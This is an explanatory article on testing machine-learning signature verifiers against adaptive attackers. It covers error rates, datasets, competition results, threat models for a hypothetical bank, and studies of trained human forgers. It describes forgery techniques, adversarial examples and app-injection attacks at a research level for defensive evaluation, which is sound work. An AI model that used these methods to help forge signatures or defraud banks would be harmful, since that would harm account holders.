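# Adaptive adversarial testing of machine-learning signature verification

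## How signature verifiers work and how they are usually tested

Signature verification is the task of deciding whether a handwritten signature comes from the person it names. Governments, courts and businesses accept signatures as proof of identity, as when a bank pays a cheque. Researchers have worked on automating the task since at least the 1970s, and current systems use machine learning. A verifier is a program that compares a submitted signature with genuine signatures from the person it names, and accepts or rejects it. An attacker wants the verifier to accept a forgery, and the target is the person whose signature the attacker forges.

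Adaptive adversarial testing means testing a verifier against attackers who choose or change their methods based on what they know about it. Most published error rates come from simpler tests that use a fixed collection of forgeries people made beforehand.

### From signature to score

An offline signature is an image of a finished signature, usually a scan or photograph. It preserves the shape but loses the order and speed of the strokes. An online signature is a recording of the pen's movement on a tablet or phone, with a position and a time for each point and, on some devices, the pressure. Timing matters because a forger who gets the shape right often gets the rhythm wrong. *GAFSV-Net* (Singhal and Sundaram, 2026) compared two versions of one online verifier on imitated signatures. The version that received only a picture of the pen's path had an error rate of 15.68%, while a comparable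 version that received the timing and pressure had an error rate of 8.42%.

Signature verification starts with enrolment, when a person supplies a few genuine signatures for the system to store as reference signatures. A new customer may have given only three to five. The verifier then turns each signature into numbers that it can compare, a step called feature extraction.

Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira built a widely used kind of feature extractor for offline signatures, described in *Learning Features for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). Their program centres the signature on a blank canvas, removes the background, shrinks the image to a standard size and passes it to a neural network called SigNet. They trained SigNet to tell apart the signatures of 531 people, then discarded the final layer, which identifies the writer, and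 kept the 2,048 numbers that feed into it as features. This assumes that features that can separate those 531 people will also be useful for people outside the training set.

Hafemann and colleagues' system uses a writer-dependent design, in which every enrolled person has a separate classifier. Each classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between two groups of points. One group represents the target's reference signatures and the other represents ordinary signatures by other people. A new signature's score depends on which side of the boundary it falls on and how far it is from the boundary. The verifier accepts the signature if the score passes a threshold. Training the SVM doesn't require forgeries of the target's signature, which a bank will rarely have.

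A writer-independent system uses one model for everybody. Dey, Dutta and colleagues (2017) gave the same name, *SigNet*, to a quite different design, a Siamese network made of two identical copies of one network. One copy processes a reference signature, the other processes the submitted signature, and each produces 128 numbers. The score is the distance D between the two sets of numbers. During training, a pair of genuine signatures by the same person incurs a penalty proportional to D², which pulls the two together. A pair of one genuine and one forged signature incurs a penalty proportional to max(0, 1 − D)², which pushes the two apart until D reaches 1. Adding a new customer requires only reference signatures, with no new training. However, writer-independent systems often did worse, at least when Hafemann and colleagues reviewed the field.

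Online verifiers have to compare recordings of different lengths. Many use dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses one recording in time until it fits the other as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. In *Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba*, Li and Yang (2026) score a signature using its DTW distances to a set of reference signatures. They add the average distance to the distance from the nearest reference, then divide the sum by the square root of the average distance among the references. The division allows for people whose signatures vary more.

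### Counting the errors

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine signatures that the verifier rejects. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of forgeries that it accepts, and it means little unless the kind of forgery is specified. A random forgery is another person's ordinary signature, submitted as the target's with no attempt at imitation. A skilled forgery is an attempt to copy the target's signature by someone who has seen it.

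A hypothetical bank lets customers deposit cheques by photographing them with a phone. Its offline verifier scores each signature from 0 to 100 and accepts any that score at or above a threshold. To test the verifier, the bank collects 1,000 genuine signatures, 200 skilled forgeries and 1,000 random forgeries, and counts the mistakes at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Genuine rejected (FRR) | Skilled forgeries accepted (FAR) | Random forgeries accepted (FAR) |
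|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 60 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |
| 70 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 80 | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. The bank's verifier has an EER of 5% against skilled forgeries, at threshold 70, and 1% against random forgeries, at threshold 50. A bank that advertised the 1% and ran the verifier at threshold 50 would accept 18% of skilled forgeries.

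The bank could also pool all 1,200 forgeries. At threshold 60, the verifier accepts 24 of them, or 2%, and rejects 2% of genuine signatures. The same verifier can therefore have an EER of 5%, 1% or 2%, and the 2% figure would change with the ratio of skilled to random forgeries in the pool.

The EER is convenient for ranking systems, but a bank doesn't have to operate at the threshold that produces it. With 10,000 genuine cheques a day and a threshold of 70, this bank would reject 500 of them, so it might well choose a lower threshold and tolerate more fraud.

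### The public datasets

Researchers seldom collect their own forgeries. They use public datasets, each with a fixed set of genuine signatures and skilled forgeries made by volunteers. CEDAR has offline signatures from 55 people, with 24 genuine signatures and 24 forgeries for each person. Each forger imitated three people, eight times each. MCYT-75 has 15 genuine signatures and 15 forgeries for each of 75 people. GPDS is larger, with 24 genuine signatures and 30 forgeries for each of 881 people, and 1,920 volunteers took part in the forging. The largest public collection of online signatures is DeepSignDB, which combines several older datasets and has about 70,000 signatures from 1,526 people.

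The usual procedure is to train on some of the people, enrol the others with a handful of references each, score their remaining genuine signatures and the forgeries, and report an equal error rate (EER). The details vary between studies. Using 12 references per person on a 160-person part of GPDS, Hafemann and colleagues obtained an EER of 3.61% on skilled forgeries with one threshold for everybody and 1.72% with the best threshold for each person. They used the test forgeries to find the personal thresholds, and left how to set them in practice to later work. The 3.61% is more relevant to a bank, which has no forgeries of most customers' signatures and so couldn't set personal thresholds this way.

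Results also depend on the dataset. Dey and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on CEDAR but only 76.83% on a 300-person part of GPDS. Hafemann and colleagues found the opposite order of difficulty, with an EER of 4.63% on CEDAR and 1.69% on the same part of GPDS. The two protocols differ in several ways, so these figures don't show which system is better. Dey and colleagues' perfect score is also very uncertain, because they trained on 50 of CEDAR's 55 people and tested on only the remaining five. They also trained their network on each dataset in turn and tested it on the others. On every dataset, the best result came from the network trained on it, which matters to a bank because its customers are in none of these datasets.

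### SVC 2021 as a standard test

Shared competitions remove some of this freedom. In 2021 the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) hosted SVC 2021, a competition for online signatures. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on On-Line Signature Verification* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with over 1,700 people and about 100 devices. Fifty-four teams registered and six submitted results. The competition had three tasks: signatures written with a stylus in an office, signatures written with a finger on a phone or tablet, and a mixture of the two.

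Teams developed their systems on DeepSignDB. The organisers then ranked the systems on a new dataset, SVC2021_EvalDB, with 194 different people. Of these, 75 signed on an office tablet and 119 installed an app and signed on their own phones, wherever they were. Four other participants together made 16 forgeries of each person's signature. For half of the forgeries they had only the image of the signature, and for the other half they also had its pen movements. This was an early and simple case of varying what the attacker knows. The organisers used machine learning to pick the best forgeries and mixed them with random ones. They also withheld the correct answers and scrambled the file names to prevent cheating.

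The competition continues as SVC-onGoing, which accepts new entries at any time. *SVC-onGoing* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) reports the standings, with separate results for each of the two kinds of forgery. A team led from the South China University of Technology had the best EER on all three tasks, with systems that combine a neural network with DTW. The last column gives the results of a plain DTW system that the organisers included for comparison.

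| Task | Winner, all forgeries | Winner, skilled only | Winner, random only | Plain DTW, all forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, stylus | 3.33% | 4.66% | 1.75% | 13.08% |
| Mobile, finger | 7.41% | 9.03% | 4.25% | 14.92% |
| Both | 6.04% | 6.79% | 4.87% | 14.67% |

The headline figures of 3.33%, 7.41% and 6.04% roughly average the results for skilled and random forgeries, like the bank's 2%. The best verifier depends on which kind of forgery the bank is worried about. The winning systems did worse than their headline figures against skilled forgeries alone. Against random forgeries alone, plain DTW beat every submitted system on the office task, with an EER of 1.00%, and on the mobile task, with 3.30%. On the mixed task, its 2.58% was just behind the 2.50% of the best entry, which was not the winner's.

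The EER also doesn't show how many genuine signatures a verifier rejects at a strict threshold. When Tolosana and colleagues set the threshold so that the system that won the office task accepted only one forgery in a thousand, it rejected around 20% of genuine signatures. On the mobile task the figure was over 40%, and few banks could accept rejection rates this high.

A team from Budapest came first on the mobile task during development, with an EER of 5.81%, but scored 13.29% on the new dataset. The team had tuned its system on signatures from the same 442 people used for the development ranking. The original rules also allowed each team to make up to 300 trial submissions during development and see the results immediately. The new people and devices may explain some of the increase in error, since the eventual winner's error also rose, from 6.58% to 7.41%, but hardly all of it.

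### Results from 2025 and 2026

Those standings date from February 2022. Progress since then looks modest in like-for-like comparisons. In September 2026, Li and Yang reported EERs on DeepSignDB of 2.44% for stylus signatures and 6.10% for finger signatures, using one threshold for all writers on each input. The SVC 2021 winner scores 2.54% and 6.99% on the same data. With a separate threshold for each writer, Li and Yang's figures fall to 0.76% and 3.20%. They do not name the kind of forgery behind these figures, and they tuned one setting separately for each part of the dataset to get the best result. They also did not test on SVC2021_EvalDB, the data that decided the competition.

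Singhal and Sundaram report results separately for skilled and random forgeries. On DeepSignDB's stylus signatures, their system has an equal error rate (EER) of 6.01% on skilled forgeries and 1.25% on random ones with four references per person, and 9.41% and 2.35% with one. The skilled-forgery EER ranges from 2.97% to 11.55% across the older datasets that make up the collection. They attribute the highest rate to people having signed in five different postures and settings, which made their genuine signatures less consistent. Bank customers who sign cheques in varied conditions presumably pose the same difficulty.

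For offline signatures, *Quasi-Synthetic Riemannian Data Generation for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2025) reports EERs below 0.4% on skilled forgeries from CEDAR and from a set of Bengali signatures, far below the 4.63% that Hafemann and colleagues obtained on CEDAR eight years earlier. The 2025 results use ten references per person and an EER computed separately for each writer, and the CEDAR test used 28 people. The test protocol has hardly changed, and *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (2026) still enrols each person with one to 12 references and reports an EER.

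### What an EER measures

An experiment by Hafemann and colleagues shows how closely these figures depend on the forgers. They trained a second version of SigNet that also learned from skilled forgeries in GPDS, hoping it would pick up general signs of forgery such as shaky lines. This lowered the EER from 2.63% to 1.72% on new people from GPDS but made no significant difference on MCYT-75 and CEDAR. The EER rose from 2.07% to 4.03% on a Brazilian dataset when tested with 15 references per person. The researchers suspect that the network had learned the habits of the GPDS forgers, which depend on things like the pens they used and the instructions they received.

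A verifier's error rate also depends on the forger's technique. *Analyzing features learned for Offline Signature Verification using Deep CNNs* (2016) reports that features of this type are particularly vulnerable to slowly traced forgeries, which match the overall shape but have poor line quality. The same verifier would have a higher error rate on a dataset with more traced forgeries, and perhaps also on one whose forgers had trained for longer.

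An EER is an error rate for particular forgers who put in a particular amount of effort. It can also be too pessimistic, since SVC 2021 kept only the best forgeries and an ordinary cheque thief may be much clumsier. The datasets all have a fixed threat model. The organisers decided before the test what the attackers could know and do, and the attacks did not respond to the system under test. The invented bank's 5% describes the 200 skilled forgeries in its file, and does not cover someone who submits a cheque, learns that the bank has refused it, and changes the signature before trying again.

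## Describing the attacker before testing

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. A tester has to write one before choosing any forgeries, because the resulting error rate applies only to attackers like those in the test. Threat models in machine-learning security usually cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) recommend adding costs, since attackers act only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

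Suppose the hypothetical bank with the cheque-deposit app runs its verifier at threshold 70, where it accepts 5% of skilled forgeries and rejects 5% of genuine signatures. The app tells the person depositing a cheque only whether the bank accepted the signature. After three refusals on one customer's account, a clerk checks any further cheques on that account by hand.

### Goals

Most attackers want the bank to accept a forgery. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) also covers attackers who want the bank to reject a genuine signature, for instance to stop a customer from using an account. It compares this to disguise, where people sign their own names in a way that lets them deny the signature later. A customer could pay a seller with a cheque signed this way, and the bank would treat it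 as a forgery.

The false acceptance rate (FAR) measures only the first of these goals. Forced rejections and disguised signatures count toward the false rejection rate (FRR), but only if the test deliberately includes them. The bank's FRR of 5% comes from people who were trying to sign normally.

The threat model should also state whether a person will look at the signature. Hafemann and colleagues study adversarial examples, inputs altered by optimisation so that the model misclassifies them while they still look ordinary to a person. One of their attacks starts with another person's genuine signature and alters it until the verifier accepts it as the target's. A clerk with no reference signature to compare it with might see nothing wrong, because the writing is natural. If no clerk looks, the attacker doesn't need to keep the alterations subtle.

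### Points of attack

An attacker can reach the bank's verifier through the camera, the connection between the phone and the bank, the stored references, or the program that updates those references.

A presentation attack happens at the sensor, for example when someone forges a signature on a paper cheque and photographs it with the app. The international standard quoted in *Biometrics* (2021) covers anything a person presents to the sensor to interfere with the system, so a disguised signature arguably counts too. These attacks require no access to the system's internals, as *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) points out.

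An injection attack replaces what the sensor captured with a digital file, for example by modifying the app to send a prepared image. This takes more technical skill but gives the attacker control over every pixel, whereas someone who prints alterations onto a handwritten signature can add ink but can't remove it. Encryption stops outsiders from swapping the image on its way to the bank, but it doesn't stop an attacker who owns the phone from swapping the image before the app encrypts it.

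Attacks on the stored references usually need an insider. Hafemann and colleagues describe altering the stored images so that they still look like the target's signature to staff but make the verifier accept somebody else's. Some verifiers automatically add newly accepted signatures to the references, so an outsider could submit altered signatures for the system to store and later get in with another person's signature.

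In a presentation attack on a fingerprint system, the sensor can sometimes detect a fake finger, but a signature forger uses the same pen and tablet as a genuine signer. *Introduction to Presentation Attacks in Signature Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues, 2023) therefore classifies forgeries by the information the forger has and how the forger uses it. The classification is for online signatures, but much of it also applies to signatures on paper.

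| Forgery | What the forger has | How the forger makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Signs their own name as usual |
| Blind | The target's name or a description | Writes it without having seen the signature |
| Static, trained | An image of the signature | Practises, then signs without a copy underneath |
| Static, blueprint | An image of the signature | Traces a copy placed on the screen |
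| Regained | An image, and software that estimates the pen's movement | Imitates the estimated movement |
| Dynamic, trained | A video or live view of the target signing | Studies and practises the movement |
| Dynamic, blueprint | A recording of the movement | Follows a moving pointer projected on the writing surface |

Dynamic forgeries are usually the closest to the original. They matter most for online verifiers, since the bank's offline verifier never receives the signature's timing. A thief with a stolen chequebook may know only the printed name. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues knew of no public dataset of such blind forgeries in online form, so the bank would have to collect its own data to test against this attacker.

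### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli, two researchers in machine-learning security, write an attacker's knowledge as a set θ. For an attacker who knows everything,

θ = (D, X, f, w).

D is the training data. X is the feature space, which for a signature verifier means the numbers the feature extractor computes. f is the learning algorithm, and w is the trained parameters. A hat over a letter marks a substitute, so D̂ is data the attacker collected from a similar source.

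Hafemann and colleagues split D in two because each new customer is a new class for the verifier to recognise. D_u contains the target's signatures, and D_b contains other people's. The distinction matters because anyone can get other people's signatures from a public dataset, while the target's may be hard to find. They then define three scenarios.

| What the attacker has | Perfect knowledge (PK) | Limited knowledge 1 (LK1) | Limited knowledge 2 (LK2) |
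|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's signatures | D_b, as used in training | D̂_b, from different people | D̂_b, from different people |
| The target's signatures | D_u, as used in training | D̂_u, other genuine ones | D̂_u, other genuine ones |
| Feature extractor | X, the real one | X, the real one | X̂, trained by the attacker |
| Learning algorithm | f | f | f |
| Classifier parameters | w | ŵ, from the attacker's own training | ŵ, from the attacker's own training |

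An attacker with perfect knowledge can compute a white-box attack using the model's actual parameters. In the other two scenarios, the attacker uses a transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute model and then applied to the real verifier.

Both limited-knowledge scenarios give the attacker more than their names suggest. An LK1 attacker has the complete feature extractor, which is plausible if the bank downloaded a published one. An LK2 attacker still knows the network's architecture and training procedure, and has several of the target's genuine signatures. The choice of scenario can decide the result of a test. With perfect knowledge, the strongest attack by Hafemann and colleagues got nearly every forgery past an undefended neural-network verifier, but under LK2 no attack got more than about 2% of forgeries through.

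### Attempts, victims, skill and money

The notation leaves out what an attacker can learn by trying. The query budget is the number of submissions the attacker can make before being stopped, which the bank's rule sets at three per account. An attacker who targets 50 customers has 150 attempts, although a refusal on one account may reveal little about another. What the attacker can learn also depends on the app's feedback. If the app displayed the score of 64 out of 100 instead of a refusal, the attacker could tell whether the next version scored higher.

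An average error rate doesn't show whether some customers' signatures are easier to forge than others. Suppose the bank's 200 skilled forgeries cover 20 customers, ten for each. The ten forgeries that the verifier accepted could be of ten different customers' signatures, or of only two customers' signatures, five for each. In the second case, an attacker who recognised those two signatures as easy would succeed half the time. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite experiments in which some people were easy targets, some were much better forgers than others, and training made forgers more dangerous. *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (2022) notes that a forger's skill also grows with time. A threat model should therefore state how long the forger has practised.

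Security evaluators already record such things under the Common Criteria, a set of international standards for evaluating security products. They rate an attack by factors that include the time, effort, expertise and information about the target that it requires. The bank has less to fear from a forger who needs three months to get a $300 cheque accepted than from one who needs an afternoon.

### Why a fixed test gives a lower bound

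Let R(v, a) be the share of forgeries made with attack a that verifier v accepts. Let T be the set of attacks in the test and F the set of all feasible attacks, meaning those that a real attacker could carry out. If every attack in T is also in F, then

max R(v, a) over T ≤ max R(v, a) over F.

Adding attacks to a set can raise its maximum but never lower it. The bank tested random and skilled forgeries, and the worse result was 5%. If experienced tracers who choose easy victims could get 12% of their forgeries accepted, the worst feasible rate would be at least 12%, and the test would understate it by at least seven percentage points. (This concerns the verifier's true rates. A rate measured on 200 forgeries can also be too high or too low by chance.)

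Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make this argument for image classifiers. They write L for the model's average loss when an attacker replaces each input with its worst permitted variation, and L̂ for the average loss when the attacker uses one particular method, which may miss the worst variation. L̂ can't exceed L, and they call the difference "obscurity". A model with high obscurity has many weaknesses that the chosen method doesn't find.

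Tuning a verifier on the test attacks can widen this gap. If the bank retrained on forgeries by its usual volunteers, their success rate might fall from 5% to 2% while the tracers' stayed at 12%, widening the gap from seven points to ten. Customers would be no safer from tracers, whose success rate could even rise, as SigNet's error rate on the Brazilian dataset did after the model learned from the GPDS forgeries.

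When Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences with stronger methods, one defended classifier's accuracy fell from 75% under the original kind of evaluation to zero, and another's fell from 36% to below 1%. A model trained on attacked images held up much better. Its accuracy was 47% under the original kind of evaluation, and they could establish only that its true accuracy was lower. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that other researchers quickly break most proposed defences, and blame this largely on how hard it is to evaluate security.

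The inequality no longer holds if T includes an attack that nobody could carry out. Suppose the bank adds a white-box attack that succeeds 98% of the time, but the bank's model never leaves a secure server. The worst tested rate becomes 98%, while the worst feasible rate may still be 12%. The bank might turn away many more genuine customers to stop an attack it will never face. The threat model should therefore include an explanation of how someone could get the knowledge and access that each tested attack requires.

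### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about which attacks deserve this effort. White-box attacks typically rely on gradients, which show how a change to each pixel would affect the score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) put the sceptical view in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this view to systems that detect network intrusions, on the grounds that outsiders don't have the model's gradients and that these systems aren't designed to take outsiders' queries. The second reason doesn't apply to the bank, because every cheque deposit is a query.

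Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research often assumes attackers can do too much, such as make more queries than real systems would allow. But they also found that the basic assumptions behind all six types of attack they examined apply to some systems in use. These findings support testing with smaller budgets, but they don't justify omitting the attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observes that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples, so gradients aren't the only concern.

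Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which are harder to fool with adversarial attacks. These models cost more to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical in most cases, because an attacker with full access to the model probably has easier options. They consider attacks with little or partial knowledge of the model realistic, but often prefer other protections against them. For example, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required in-person registration and a cryptographic key.

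They support their position with a break-even calculation. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, c_n is the cost of an ordinary error and c_a is the cost of a successful attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong as often on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, a robust model pays for itself if it loses less accuracy than

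z = c_a p A / (c_n (1 − p) + c_a p).

(This follows from their first equation. Their simplified version is missing a factor of z.) In their example, both kinds of error are equally bad, the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. This gives z = 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The bank's verifier is also 95% accurate at threshold 70. Suppose that one of its 10,000 daily cheques is an attack. If a wrong refusal and a successful forgery cost the same, z is about 0.01 percentage points, or one extra refusal a day, and a robust verifier is hardly ever worthwhile. But a forgery costs a bank more. If a wrong refusal costs $5 in a clerk's time and a successful forgery costs $2,500, z rises to 4.5 points, and the bank could accept about 450 extra refusals a day.

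That figure depends on the assumption that every attack succeeds, which is roughly right for a white-box attacker but far too pessimistic for one with limited knowledge. At a 2% success rate, one attack a day costs the bank $50 on average, so stopping every attack would justify only ten extra refusals a day. The bank therefore has to decide which attackers are feasible before it can settle the question.

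Raff and colleagues list banks among the exceptions that should make robustness a primary concern, because the rewards for attackers are high. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies improve their other security. They recommend that organisations such as banks catalogue the plausible attacks on each model, which is close to writing a threat model.

### Attacker profiles for the bank

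The bank can combine these choices into a few profiles and design a test for each. The details below are assumptions, and a real bank would draw on its own fraud records. The technical outsider's profile also assumes that the supplier has published the verifier's design.

| Attacker | Goal and point of attack | Knowledge | Attempts and feedback | Skill and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chequebook thief | Gets a forgery accepted by photographing a paper cheque | The target's printed name | One or two cheques before the customer notices; accepted or refused | No practice, no money |
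| Practised forger | Gets a forgery accepted by photographing a paper cheque | An old cheque signed by each target; chooses simple signatures | Three per account, on several accounts; accepted or refused | Weeks of practice, little money |
| Technical outsider | Gets a forgery accepted by injecting a file through a modified app | Several signatures by the target, public datasets and a substitute model (LK2) | Three per account, on many accounts; accepted or refused | Programming skill, a few thousand dollars |
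| Insider | Gets a forgery accepted by altering stored references or copying the model for an accomplice | The feature extractor (LK1) or everything (PK) | Unlimited trials on a copy, with scores | Staff access, with a risk of prosecution |
| Customer in disguise | Gets their own signature rejected by signing a paper cheque differently | Their own signature and past cheques | A few cheques; hears from the payee | No special skill or money |

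## Testing with trained human forgers

The practised forger on the bank's list of attackers has an old cheque to copy and several weeks to practise. A tester can imitate this attacker by training people to forge. The forgers in public datasets have had little training. The volunteer forgers in *BiosecurID* (2021), for example, practised for at most a minute before each forgery.

In *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti measured how much more successful forgers can become through selection and training. They compared several kinds of forger against the same online verifier. The forgers copied handwritten phrases rather than signatures, so the results are less directly relevant to a bank.

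### Choosing and training the forgers

Fifty people wrote on tablet computers over two months, producing 11,038 samples in three rounds. In the first round, each person wrote five two-word phrases ten times each, as naturally as possible. Each person also wrote 65 other phrases once, and the researchers later used these to make synthetic forgeries.

About two weeks later, the same people wrote the five phrases again and then forged each other's writing. The researchers assigned the samples by writing style, handedness and gender. Each person made 17 forgeries after seeing a still image of the writing (static forgeries) and another 17 after watching a real-time replay of the pen's movement (dynamic forgeries).

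For the third round, Ballard and colleagues assumed that a serious attacker would choose victims with a suitable handwriting style, know how verifiers work and make some effort. They picked nine people who had forged better than average in the second round, but left out some of the best forgers. They classified handwriting as cursive, block or mixed, depending on how often the writer joined neighbouring letters, and assigned three forgers to each style based on which style they copied well. The forgers also received a short explanation, with examples, of the shapes and timings that verifiers measure.

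Each of the nine forgers then forged 15 samples. Nine of the samples came from the ten people whose writing was easiest to forge, and the researchers chose the other six at random. The tablet replayed the original while the forger practised underneath it. Forgers could save attempts, replay them to compare with the original, and submit the one they thought best. The session took about two hours.

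Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose report in *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics*, a companion paper on the same data, that the nine forgers made 14 attempts on average, and that one wrote a single phrase 106 times before being satisfied. The forgers worked without learning whether the verifier would accept their work.

### The verifier they attacked

The verifier computed 36 features from each sample, 15 of them about shape and 21 about timing. For each feature, it took the lowest and highest values among a person's enrolment samples and widened that range by a tolerance. If someone took between 3,000 and 3,399 milliseconds to write a phrase, a tolerance of 10% would allow anything between about 2,960 and 3,439. The verifier counted the features that fell outside their ranges as errors, and accepted the sample if there were few enough.

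The researchers chose the 36 features from 144 candidates, mainly by how hard each one was to forge. They scored each feature as

Q = (a − r + 1) / 2,

where a is the share of dynamic forgeries that missed the permitted range and r is the share of genuine samples that missed it. A feature that forgers always miss and genuine writers never miss has a Q of 1. Total writing time had the highest score, 0.87, so forgers missed it 74 percentage points more often than genuine writers did. The timing features scored between 0.68 and 0.87 and the shape features between 0.60 and 0.81. Timing was generally harder to copy, even for people who had just watched a replay.

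### What training added

The table shows the equal error rates (EERs) from both papers. A naive forgery, like a random forgery, is another person's ordinary writing, but both people wrote the same phrase. The companion paper also tested an older set of 24 features.

| Forgery | Main paper, 36 features | Companion paper, 36 features | Companion paper, 24 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5.5% | Not given | Not given |
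| Static | 6.0% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Dynamic | 7.9% | 8.2% | 12.8% |
| Trained | 20.6% | 20.1% | 23.2% |

In the main paper, showing forgers an image or a replay made little difference to the EER, while training them raised it far more. Ballard and colleagues write that a test with naive forgeries would overestimate the system's security "by nearly 375%". The figure should be about 275%, because the trained forgers' EER is about 3.7 times the naive one (20.6 ÷ 5.5).

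Comparing EERs understates the danger to a verifier already in use. The EER for dynamic forgeries falls at a threshold of seven errors, and the EER for trained forgeries at four. A company that set its threshold using dynamic forgeries would allow seven errors and so accept more than 20.6% of the trained forgeries. At seven errors, the false acceptance rate (FAR) of the nine forgers rose between the second and third rounds by 47 percentage points for mixed handwriting, 34 for block and 18 for cursive. The verifier must therefore have accepted at least 47% of the trained forgeries of mixed handwriting. Ballard and colleagues consider it invalid to compare trained and untrained forgers at a fixed threshold, because the trained ones knew more. But a company that sets its threshold before trained forgers appear will face them at that same threshold.

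These increases come from comparing the same nine people before and after training, so the selection of good forgers can't explain them. Some of the nine probably got lucky in the second round and would have done worse in the third without training. Easier targets explain little of the increases. The third round deliberately included more of them, but when the researchers rebalanced the results so that both rounds had the same mix of targets, the EER only fell from 20.6% to 20.0%.

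It's less clear which part of the training mattered, because the experiment changed several things at once. The forgers worked in a style that suited them, knew what the verifier measured, and could compare their attempts with the original. They also had four to eight minutes for each forgery, compared with less than three in the second round.

### When trying to forge makes a forgery worse

Ballard and colleagues also submitted writing by people who weren't imitating anyone but whose style resembled the target's. For instance, they presented one cursive writer's phrase as another's. At some thresholds, the verifier accepted such writing more often than static or dynamic forgeries.

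The researchers explain this by saying that people who concentrate on forging write unnaturally. According to the feature scores, the three hardest features to forge were the total writing time, the number of times the pen stopped moving horizontally, and the number of times it stopped moving vertically. This suggests that someone who carefully copies a shape gets all three wrong by slowing down and hesitating, while someone who writes normally in a similar style may get them roughly right out of habit.

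This gives testers a baseline that takes little effort to obtain. If a team of forgers does no better than ordinary writing in the same style, the team needs more practice before its results can tell testers much about skilled attackers. The effect is probably weaker for the bank's offline verifier, where hesitation shows only in the ink, such as in shaky lines.

### How far the results carry over

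The 20.6% comes from only 135 forgeries by nine people. The researchers removed unusual samples and excluded the roughly 8.7% of people who wrote too inconsistently, which left 79.2% of the data. A bank could hardly turn away so many customers, and keeping them would raise its error rates. However, the test also made the verifier more lenient with forgeries than it would have been in use. It used all of a person's samples as references when judging forgeries but only some of them when judging genuine writing, and more samples mean wider ranges.

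The researchers selected the 36 features using the same dynamic forgeries that they then used to measure the dynamic EER, which makes the 7.9% look better than it should. With the 24 older features, which they did not select this way, the EER for trained forgeries was 1.8 times the EER for dynamic ones, compared with 2.5 times for the 36 features in the same paper. Training still mattered a great deal, but some of the contrast in the main paper probably comes from selecting the features this way.

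The forgers copied phrases such as "solo concert" instead of signatures because of privacy concerns and strict rules on research with human subjects. Ballard and colleagues accept that their conclusions don't directly apply to true signatures, which are more stylised. Signatures could be harder or easier to forge than these phrases. People have practised their signatures for years and may write them more consistently than an unfamiliar phrase, which would allow a stricter threshold. But a signature can also be a short scrawl that's easy for a forger to learn.

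The main paper calls its results system-independent because it evaluates the writing and not a particular product. This is hard to accept, because changing the features lowered the dynamic EER from 12.8% to 8.2% in the companion paper. A modern neural verifier might be better or worse at resisting trained forgers, but a limited search found no repeat of the experiment on one. The closest later work is *Acoustic Sensing Based on Online Handwritten Signature Verification* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which used forgers who practised from screen recordings to test an unusual verifier that tracks the pen with a phone's speaker and microphone.

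### Practice on real signatures

Two smaller steps towards trained forgers do use real signatures. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues (2009), in *Robustness of Signature Verification Systems to Imitators with Increasing Skills*, tested one online and two offline verifiers on signatures from 133 people in BiosecurID. Three people forged each signature in four sessions over four months, with more help each time:

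| Level | What the forger saw | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The signature's image, once | None |
| 2 | The signature's image, once | One minute |
| 3 | The pen's movement, three times | One minute |
| 4 | The pen's movement, as often as the forger wanted | One minute |

The online verifier's error rate rose with each level from 1 to 4, while the offline verifiers did clearly worse only at level 4. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the extra help mainly improved the forgers' pen movement, which offline verifiers don't receive. But the same three people forged the same signatures at every level, so they may also have improved through familiarity. A minute of practice from an image seems to add little risk for the bank, but the bank's practised forger has weeks to prepare.

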